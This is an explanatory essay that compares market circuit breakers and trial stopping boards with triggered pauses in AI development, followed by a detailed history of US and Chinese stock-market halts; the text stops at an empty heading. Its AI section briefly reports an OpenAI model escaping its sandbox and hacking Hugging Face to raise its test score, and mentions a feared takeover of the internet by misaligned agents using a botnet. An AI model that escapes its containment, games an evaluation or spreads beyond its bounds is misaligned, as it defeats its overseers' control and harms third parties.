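# Market circuit breakers and clinical trial stopping boards as models for triggered pauses in AI development

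## What a triggered pause is and why AI developers are discussing one

A triggered pause is a halt that starts when a condition fixed in advance is met, or when a body named in advance finds that it has been met. The trigger is the measurement or finding that starts the halt. Two older institutions work this way. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move by a set amount. Many clinical trials have a data and safety monitoring board (monitoring board), a group of independent experts who review the results as they accumulate and advise whether the trial should continue. In 2026 frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, began to discuss in public whether their own work needs a similar mechanism. In AI research, "circuit breaker" also refers to an unrelated technique for interrupting a model's harmful outputs.

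The best-known call for an AI pause had no trigger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a halt of at least six months, to begin at once regardless of what models could do. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other researchers and executives signed (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks the idea made little sense at the time because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A trigger partly answers this objection because it ties the start of a halt to something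 a model can do or has done. It also requires advocates to commit beforehand to what would count as a reason to stop, which the 2023 signatories did not have to do.

A ban may also have no provision for ending. Some authors hold that nobody should ever develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that an agreement built on that view would need no clause for ending it. The Future of Life Institute's later call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human ability, drew over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The call includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it has a restart condition, something that must happen before the halted activity may resume, but no trigger.

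### Five questions

Every halting system must specify what to measure, who reads the measurement, who must stop, for how long, and what restarts the activity. A stock exchange monitors a price index and halts everyone who trades there for a period written into the rule, then conducts an orderly reopening. A clinical trial monitoring board follows a less mechanical process. It compares patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, its advice concerns one trial, and a trial that stops may never start again.

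AI companies' promises to pause have tended to leave out most of the details. Many developers publish safety frameworks, documents that describe the dangers they test for and what they would do on finding one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, examined one that contains a commitment to "pause development when necessary" and objected that it gave no detail on what precisely would trigger the pause. The commitment settles only who would stop, because the company is binding itself.

 

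Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more detailed. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarizes it, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt frontier work in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and let it resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its stock of computing power (compute), inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The halt starts at a level of capability and ends on a date. The same paper describes a drawback of this combination, which is that compute keeps growing while both sides comply. A government that cheats late in the pause therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheats early, even though the gap in capability is the same.

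Negotiators have historically left the terms for restarting vague. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their drafters mostly described how a single dissatisfied state could leave.

### Rules, judgment and two ways to be wrong

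Some halts are automatic, as when trading stops because a measure has crossed a set threshold, and nobody has to argue for them first. Others happen only when a board or an official judges that the evidence is bad enough. An automatic rule is fast and leaves little room for lobbying when the threshold is reached, but it covers only the dangers its writers thought to measure, and anyone who knows the threshold can prepare for it. People exercising judgment can take account of things nobody foresaw, though they are slower and the parties who have to stop must trust them.

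Finke describes nearly the same tension in the conditions for ending a halt, between accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether the danger has passed) and verifiability (whether everyone can agree that the condition holds). A fixed time limit is trivial to verify, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the wait to prepare a burst of new work. A council of experts might judge the risk more accurately, but governments may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council and resent being bound by it. In the scenario Finke considers, accuracy matters more.

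The US government has already held back AI models based on officials' judgment. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials had concluded that its capabilities resembled those that had led to earlier restrictions on two Anthropic models. Officials used the earlier case as a rough benchmark, though nobody had published it as a threshold.

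Both kinds of halt can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a halt when the danger is absent, and a missed alarm is a failure to halt when the danger is real. Moving a threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better measurement.

Suppose a halt causes a loss of *F* whether or not it was needed, and a timely halt entirely prevents a harm that would cause a loss of *M*. If the probability of harm without a halt is *p*, halting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F*/*M*. If the loss from the harm would be a hundred times the loss from a halt, anyone who puts the probability of harm above 1 percent should halt, and should expect most of the resulting halts to be false alarms.

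For AI both quantities are in dispute. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents, one pursuing ends its developers did not intend, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The losses from a pause include postponed benefits and money already committed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A developer that stops alone would bear nearly all of *F*, while *M* would fall largely on everyone else, so a company that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high. There is also no track record from which to estimate *p*. Exchanges can test a proposed threshold against decades of daily prices, but nobody has a comparable series of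 AI disasters.

### What there is to pause

Developing a frontier model takes several stages, and a pause could halt any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Internal use by the company's staff begins during or after training, and public release comes last.

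A halt on one stage of AI development can leave the others running. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. If he is right, a freeze on pretraining alone would have stopped very little of that progress. His inference is uncertain because Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on little data. Pretraining has also been improving again since GPT-5.3.

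Public release is the easiest stage for outsiders to see, but a pause that stopped only releases would leave much of AI development untouched. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. A model that no customer has used can therefore help build its successor, and it can also do damage. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on an internal test, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026).

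### The calls of June and July 2026

Anthropic published its post on 4 June, according to Scientific American. In it, Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. They argued that this point was getting closer, though they did not claim that anyone had reached it. The length of task that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven. On a recurring test in which Claude rewrites a small model's training code to run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

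Some of the post's evidence is weaker than it first appears, as its footnotes help show. One experiment tested whether Claude would have chosen a better next step at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. By April 2026, the best model did so 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher had room to improve. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Favaro and Clark themselves identify judgment about which problems are worth working on as the remaining gap.

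They therefore argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier AI development or halt it for a while. A credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would also have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, but that would mostly change who was in the lead. Anthropic had gone further in 2023, when it pledged to halt work that might be dangerous. In 2026, the Los Angeles Times noted, it dropped the pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

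The second call came on 28 July, days after the news of the Hugging Face attack. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow development ready, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

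Support varied by company. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI employees. He found xAI, Musk's company, conspicuously missing. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

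Critics such as Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply is that a company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These halts show that companies can stop some of their own work, but neither obliged a competitor to do anything. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same problem between countries, asking why China would wait if American developers paced themselves.

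People who want a way to slow or stop AI development disagree about how far they would use it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed a text asking for one because the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, but a colleague who also signed said he was not in favor of stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and argues for slowing down instead. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of trigger, but Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

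Business Standard observed that the July signatories did not specify any mechanism. Proposals have followed, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which developers would agree not to cross common limits until they reach a stated safety milestone. In July, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, asked developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

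## The halt of all US stock trading: rules since 1988 and the four halts of March 2020

US exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987, when trading nearly stopped without a coordinated halt. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 31 percent between the close on 13 October and the close on 19 October, including a fall of 508 points, or 22.6 percent, on 19 October alone. The next day, heavy selling forced halts in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading around midday without coordinating. Rumors spread that some clearinghouses, the firms that guarantee the settlement of trades, had failed.

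President Reagan appointed a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady and gave it 60 days to explain what had happened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced much of the speed of the fall to a few institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling mechanically as prices drop to limit losses. On 19 October the programs of three such institutions sold just under $2 billion in the stock market. Other firms sold because they expected the insurers to sell more. Stocks lost about $1 trillion in value even though only 3 percent of publicly traded shares changed hands.

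The task force concluded that stocks, stock options and stock-index futures (contracts on the future value of an index) were economically a single market, and it recommended circuit breakers coordinated across all three. It reasoned that extreme selling will interrupt trading one way or another, and that a planned halt is better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

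John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, accepted much of the task force's analysis but did not endorse additional circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis*. Robert Kirby, a member of the task force, thought the government's eventual plan for a halt at 250 points was too timid. He told the paper, in *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*, that he would prefer a 15-minute halt at 100 points, so that halts became "a routine part of the marketplace".

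### From points to percentages

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first rule on 19 October 1988, a year to the day after the crash. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. At the time those falls equaled 12 and 19 percent. The officials who proposed the figures expected quarterly reviews to keep the percentages roughly constant, but the thresholds did not change as stock prices rose. By July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent, a kind of drift that can affect any trigger written in fixed units.

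The SEC pressed the exchanges to reserve halts for declines of "historic proportions", the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. That October, in *Circuit Breakers* (1997), the economist Susan Phillips questioned the common view that the mechanism was a success. She pointed out that no fall had ever triggered it, so nobody had experience of restarting the market.

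The circuit breakers were first triggered 13 days later, on 27 October 1997, amid turmoil in Asian markets. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. It resumed at 3:06, and the Dow's loss reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30. The second halt was supposed to last an hour, but less than an hour of the session remained, so the market closed early. The Dow finished 7.18 percent down and gained 4.71 percent the next day.

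The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) draws on a reconstruction of the trading and interviews with the twelve most active brokerage firms and three mutual fund groups. Every firm said the first threshold was too low. The Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff saw little sign that buyers were running out. Most firms had their traders wait out the 30-minute halt.

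In the 24 minutes before the second halt, the stocks in the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies, fell ten times as fast as they had in the morning. Traders blamed a magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a halt threshold because people want to trade before the halt, but the staff would not draw that conclusion from one event. One firm lost more than $1 million on an options position that it could not close in time. In later testimony the SEC described the market as "working efficiently" when the halts began, which would make both halts false alarms.

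In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and they adjusted the length of each halt to the time of day so that trading could normally end at the usual hour. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 made these thresholds look too high. The Dow dropped about 9 percent by 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes, and some securities traded as low as one cent. No market-wide halt occurred because the fall never reached 10 percent, and the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. in any case. The exchanges responded with the present thresholds, which the SEC approved in 2012.

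| Year | Index | Fall that stops trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 or 400 points (then 12% or 19%) | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow | 250 or 400 points (then 4.5% or 7%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 or 550 points (then 5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% or 30% | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |

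Each large change to the rules came after the existing rules had failed. The current first threshold, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close, lies between the 4.5 percent fall that stopped trading needlessly in 1997 and the 9 percent fall that did not stop it in 2010. Between 1962 and early 2021, the index fell at least that far on 16 days.

### The present rule, step by step

The reference price is the S&P 500's value at 4:00 p.m. on the previous trading day. At 7:00 a.m., and again at 8:00, a central data processor that combines price reports from different exchanges calculates levels 7 percent (Level 1), 13 percent (Level 2) and 20 percent (Level 3) below that price. From 9:30, when regular trading begins, the processor checks a new index value against these levels every second.

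If the index falls to Level 1 before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes. A further fall to Level 2 before 3:25 p.m. stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day. From 3:25 p.m. on, neither level halts trading, because the SEC wants an orderly close at 4:00. A fall to Level 3 at any time ends trading for the day.

The S&P 500 closed at 2,972.37 on Friday 6 March 2020, so the levels for Monday 9 March were:

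- Level 1: 2,972.37 × 0.93 = about 2,764
- Level 2: 2,972.37 × 0.87 = about 2,586
- Level 3: 2,972.37 × 0.80 = about 2,378

Over that weekend news about Covid-19 had worsened and oil prices had collapsed. The index crossed Level 1 at 9:34:13 a.m., four minutes into the session. At 9:49:13 the exchanges began their reopening auctions, which match the orders collected for each stock at a single price and restart trading in it. The index recovered to 5.5 percent below Friday's close, then fell again and finished 7.6 percent down. At its lowest it was still about 150 points above Level 2.

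The levels change each day with the previous close. People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed Level 1 for 12 March at 2,549.48, about 215 points lower than on Monday 9 March. The rule therefore responds only to how far the index falls within one day. An index that lost 6 percent on each of five consecutive days would lose more than a quarter of its value without setting off a halt.

Trading resumes after 15 minutes, and no one has to show first that the cause of the fall has gone away. This suits the rule's purpose, which is to give investors time to take in news and buyers time to come forward. When the SEC and the futures regulator approved the first version, they said they were not trying to stop prices from reaching new levels.

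The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) rejected a trigger based on a product that firms can trade, such as a fund that tracks the index, because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of a single product. In December 2020 a surge of orders pushed the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. An index is harder to distort, but one private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the S&P 500. Although the company calculates it separately at three data centers and compares the results, the group still called the index a single point of failure. The company said it would arrange for an independent body to run a backup calculation.

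### Why everyone stops at once

Each US stock exchange imposes the halt through its own rule rather than under a single law. The exchanges file their rules with the SEC, which must find them consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 before approving them. The New York Stock Exchange's version is Rule 7.12, and Cboe's BYX exchange made a substantively identical filing, according to *SRO Proposes to Make Permanent Pilot Program on Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. Brokers also trade shares away from the exchanges. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, covers that trading with its own Rule 6121.02, according to *FINRA, Nasdaq Propose Permanent Adoption of Pilot Program on Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*.

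The exchanges all follow the same halt rules, so none can gain by staying open while the others stop. If only one exchange halted, sellers would take their orders to another, and the exchange that halted would lose business without slowing the fall in prices.

Options exchanges' rules require them to halt whenever the stock market does. Futures come under a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and the largest futures exchange for stock indexes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), halted trading manually in 2020. On each of the four days, New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) staff opened a conference call with the other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold. When NYSE staff announced the halt, CME staff stopped trading in the affected contracts.

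The markets did not all stop at the same moment. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and other listed securities halted on time, but traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and related options contracts in the minute or so before CME also stopped, and those trades stood. Options markets canceled roughly 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

Exchanges also rehearse halts. The data processors run tests four times a year, and the firms designated for testing must take part at least once a year and attest to whether they could receive the halt and restart messages and send orders afterwards. When the exchanges prepared in 2019 to simulate the morning after a Level 3 closure, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening. They adopted a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September.

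### What stays open

Traders can still prepare to trade during a halt. In the halt of 18 March 2020, most of Cboe's exchanges accepted new orders and cancellations and queued the orders for the reopening.

Coordinated halts do not apply before 9:30 a.m. or during evening trading. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper by the trading firm Optiver, argues for extending them to those hours. Futures trade overnight under separate limits, which in March 2020 were tighter than the stock market's. Before the first three halts, the main S&P 500 futures contract had already fallen 5 percent, the most allowed, so nobody could tell from its price whether stocks would open 7 percent down. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7 percent. It also now reopens futures five minutes before a stock halt ends, so investors can see a price before the reopening auctions.

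The rules also do not cover bonds, currencies or stock exchanges abroad. The day after the early close of 1997, stocks fell 14 percent in Hong Kong and 4 percent in Tokyo. SEC staff thought the early close might have contributed, but foreign markets had often fallen after bad days in New York when trading had not closed early.

### The halts of March 2020

All four halts under the present thresholds in March 2020 were at Level 1, and they happened within ten days.

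| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had completed an opening auction on their main exchange. After the first halt, some industry members had questioned stopping a market that had barely started. A task force considered measuring from 9:45 instead, or setting a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. It rejected both because the opening is often the most volatile part of the day and because traders had by then learned how the existing rule worked. Kirby had made a similar case for familiarity in 1988. The market reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the working group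 attributed partly to practice.

The working group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from six financial firms, among them BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. Some members ran the system they were assessing, and others traded under it. The group compared the four halt days with the calm month of January 2020 and with the other days of the turbulent stretch from 24 February to 1 May. It looked at the size of auctions, the number of shares buyers and sellers offered at the best prices, and quote volatility, which is the typical change from one second to the next in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices.

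Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions combined were on average about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts did not appear to drive buyers and sellers away. The group also found no sign that the thresholds had drawn prices towards them. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent but stopped falling before it reached Level 1, and after each halt it stopped falling before it reached Level 2.

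The group's strongest claim was that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. Volatility did fall after the reopenings, but the report is inconsistent about how far. According to its conclusions, volatility fell to near January levels, but the discussion of its chart reports this only for exchange-traded products, such as index funds. For ordinary stocks, volatility settled at about the level of the turbulent comparison period.

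The SEC was not persuaded that the halts had caused even this decline. Three came so early in the day that there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with the trading after the halt. Volatility in US stocks is usually highest at the opening and drops during the day, so it would probably have fallen anyway. In some groups of stocks, volatility seemed to rise after a halt. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the rule permanent, the SEC called the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. It did accept that the halts had worked mechanically and had caused no apparent harm.

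A World Federation of Exchanges analysis of detailed trade and quote data was more favorable to the halts. According to DerivSource's summary, returns on average stabilized and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. But the federation represents the businesses that operate the halts, and its study covers the same four events. Researchers cannot observe how 9 March would have gone without a halt, and days that set off a halt are by definition unusual.

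### Making the rule permanent

The 2012 version was still a pilot that the exchanges had to keep renewing. In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make it permanent without changing the thresholds, the length of the halts or the index. The SEC held back approval because the proposal did not require continuing review of whether the design still suited the market, or require the exchange itself to take part in tests.

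The exchange added both in February 2022, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March. Within six months of any halt, the exchanges and FINRA must now send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the mechanism after any market decline of more than 5 percent, even if trading doesn't stop, and whenever one of them changes its reopening procedure. These reviews make it less likely that the thresholds will become outdated through neglect, as the 1988 thresholds did.

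Level 3, which closes the market for the rest of the day after a 20 percent fall, had the least evidence behind it of any part of the rule. The index had never come near a fall that large while the present rule was in force, so neither the working group nor the SEC had any data on how traders would behave as a Level 3 closure approached. The SEC approved it because it reasoned that such a fall would force investors to rethink their strategies and that they would need time to do so.

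## Two halting systems that went badly: China in January 2016 and US stocks on 24 August 2015

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. The rule followed the American design but set its thresholds lower and closer together. If the CSI 300, an index of the 300 largest stocks on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, rose or fell 5 percent before 2:45 p.m., trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move closed both markets for the rest of the day, according to China Daily (2016). In the United States the first two thresholds are 7 and 13 percent, and only a 20 percent fall ends the session.

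### Four days in January

On Monday 4 January prices fell from the 9:30 opening. The 15-minute halt began at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Trading resumed at about 1:28, the index fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes, and both exchanges closed for the day.

There was no halt on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Thursday 7 January the index fell 5 percent soon after the opening, and when trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent in one minute, DW reported. The exchanges closed less than half an hour after they had opened, and the halt took up 15 minutes of that, so investors had less than 15 minutes to trade all day. Share prices were by then 12 percent below their end-of-December level in Shanghai and 15 percent below it in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a Bank of Finland bulletin.

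That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which had approved the rule, suspended it from the next day. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the commission's spokesman said the mechanism "was not the main reason for the market slump" but that its negative effect had outweighed its positive effect. Jackson's *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty* (2016) reported that on Friday, without the circuit breaker, the CSI 300 fell briefly in the morning and then rose to a gain of about 2 percent. The rebound fits the view that the rule had worsened the selling, although a single day's rise could have had many causes.

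### Why a threshold might attract prices

The usual explanation for the second fall on each day is the magnet effect, which traders in New York had also blamed in 1997. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave the idea a formal basis. An investor who needs to sell a large holding by the end of the day would normally sell it in small lots, because a big order pushes the price down. Once a halt looks likely, the investor risks being stuck with unsold shares by waiting, and so sells sooner at a worse price. If many investors do this at once, their orders push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

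Halting several markets together does not remove this incentive. Subrahmanyam also modeled a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders in the model move from the main market to the smaller one before the halt, so prices become steadier on the main market and more volatile on the smaller one.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled who sells before a halt. In their model, investors disagree about companies' prospects, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. The optimists can borrow safely only if they can sell as prices fall, which a halt would prevent. They therefore sell shares before trading stops to pay down their debts, and the pessimists buy those shares only at a lower price.

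Volatility rises near the threshold because bad news both reduces what the shares are worth and makes a halt more likely, which gives the borrowers another reason to sell. Trading volume jumps, and sudden large falls become more likely relative to sudden large gains. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) state that the circuit breaker's presence raises the chance that the price will reach the trigger.

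In the model, a circuit breaker's effect on welfare depends on why people trade, according to the abstract of a later draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023) reprinted. A halt hurts investors who trade to share risk, because it stops them from passing on risk when they most need to. It can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

This reasoning suggests that China's thresholds were a bad combination. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day. Missing 15 minutes of trading costs most investors little, but being unable to sell overnight can cost them a lot, so anyone who might want to sell that day had a strong reason to sell immediately. Analysts at the time called the trigger levels too low and too close together, according to *China suspends market circuit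 breaker mechanism after stock market rout*.

New York's experience supports this. On 27 October 1997 the Dow's two thresholds were less than three percentage points apart, and the market reached the second one 24 minutes after reopening. In March 2020 the first two thresholds were six points apart, and the S&P 500 never reached the second.

### Why the magnet effect is hard to test

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. Older research is less clear, according to a review by two SEC economists, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). It cites a study of the 1997 halts by Goldstein and Kavajecz, which found that traders sped up as a halt became more likely, consistent with the magnet effect. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman also found that a circuit breaker led people to trade earlier, but it did not affect how well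 prices reflected information.

The clearest evidence against the effect comes from the March 2020 halts, in which the exchanges' working group found no sign of it. But the group could examine only a few turbulent weeks.

Studies of price limits, which forbid trading beyond a set price, are also inconclusive. Moise and Flaherty cite work on US futures by Ma, Rao and Sears, who found that prices tended to steady or reverse after reaching a limit. The limit may have calmed a panic, or traders rushing to trade before the limit was reached may have pushed the price too far, so that it bounced back afterwards.

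It is hard to test cleanly whether an approaching halt speeds up a fall, because market-wide halts are rare and nobody can observe the same day without the rule. The same problem applies to the calming effect claimed for the halts of 2020. When an index has fallen 5 percent, the cause is usually bad news, and that news may well take it to 7 percent even if there is no halt at that level.

A circuit breaker may also have two opposing effects on a market run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against such runs. Investors who trust that a halt will stop a run have less reason to join it, while those who fear being unable to sell during a halt have more. Price data show only the combined effect.

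One way to weaken the effect might be to make it harder for traders to rush to trade before a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering a halt when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level, and shows in a mathematical model that this reduces the side effects. Its usefulness in practice would depend on how well traders could predict the new trigger.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

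A much shorter halt had worked well during the Flash Crash. Investors were already nervous that afternoon about Greek government debt when a fund manager's algorithm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4 billion according to Drum (2010). *The Flash Crash*, a journal article that quotes the official investigation, reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

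At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a given level. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to rise.

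The algorithm that had contributed to the fall kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers a moment to return. Prices might have turned without it, but the day's low coincided with the pause to the second, which is stronger evidence of an effect than most halts provide. Five seconds was also too short for anyone to gain much by selling ahead of the pause.

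The pause applied only to futures. Buyers also disappeared for individual shares, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Moise and Flaherty record that the exchanges later canceled those trades.

### Price bands for single stocks

In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing individual stocks. If a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, its listing exchange stopped trading in it for at least five minutes. Because the rule reacted to the price of completed trades, one mistaken trade could set off a pause. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced it with a system called limit up-limit down, which works as follows:

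1. A central processor calculates a reference price for each stock, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes.
2. The processor sets a band around that price. For stocks above $3, the band is 5 percent in each direction for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most others. In 2015 both bands doubled during the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day.
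3. Nobody may trade outside the band. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the stock enters a 15-second limit state.
4. If traders fill or cancel the orders at the edge of the band within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses the stock on every market for at least five minutes and then restarts it with a reopening auction.

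A large company's stock with a reference price of $100 can therefore trade between $95 and $105 for most of the day, and in 2015 it could trade between $90 and $110 just after the market opened. If a fall came from a momentary lack of buyers, the 15-second wait gives new buyers time to appear and avoids an unnecessary halt.

Moise and Flaherty examined how often limit states and pauses occurred in the summer of 2014. Smaller and less-traded securities averaged about two limit states each per day, but only about 15 percent of them entered a limit state at all. About one limit state in 500 led to a pause. Prices tended to return to within the earlier band after a pause, which suggests that some pauses still stopped trading over temporary gaps. Pauses became rarer for large stocks than under the 2010 rule but more common for the others, and the number of canceled trades did not fall overall.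 Many of the events in the less-traded securities stemmed from unreliable reference prices, a weakness that became important a year later.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

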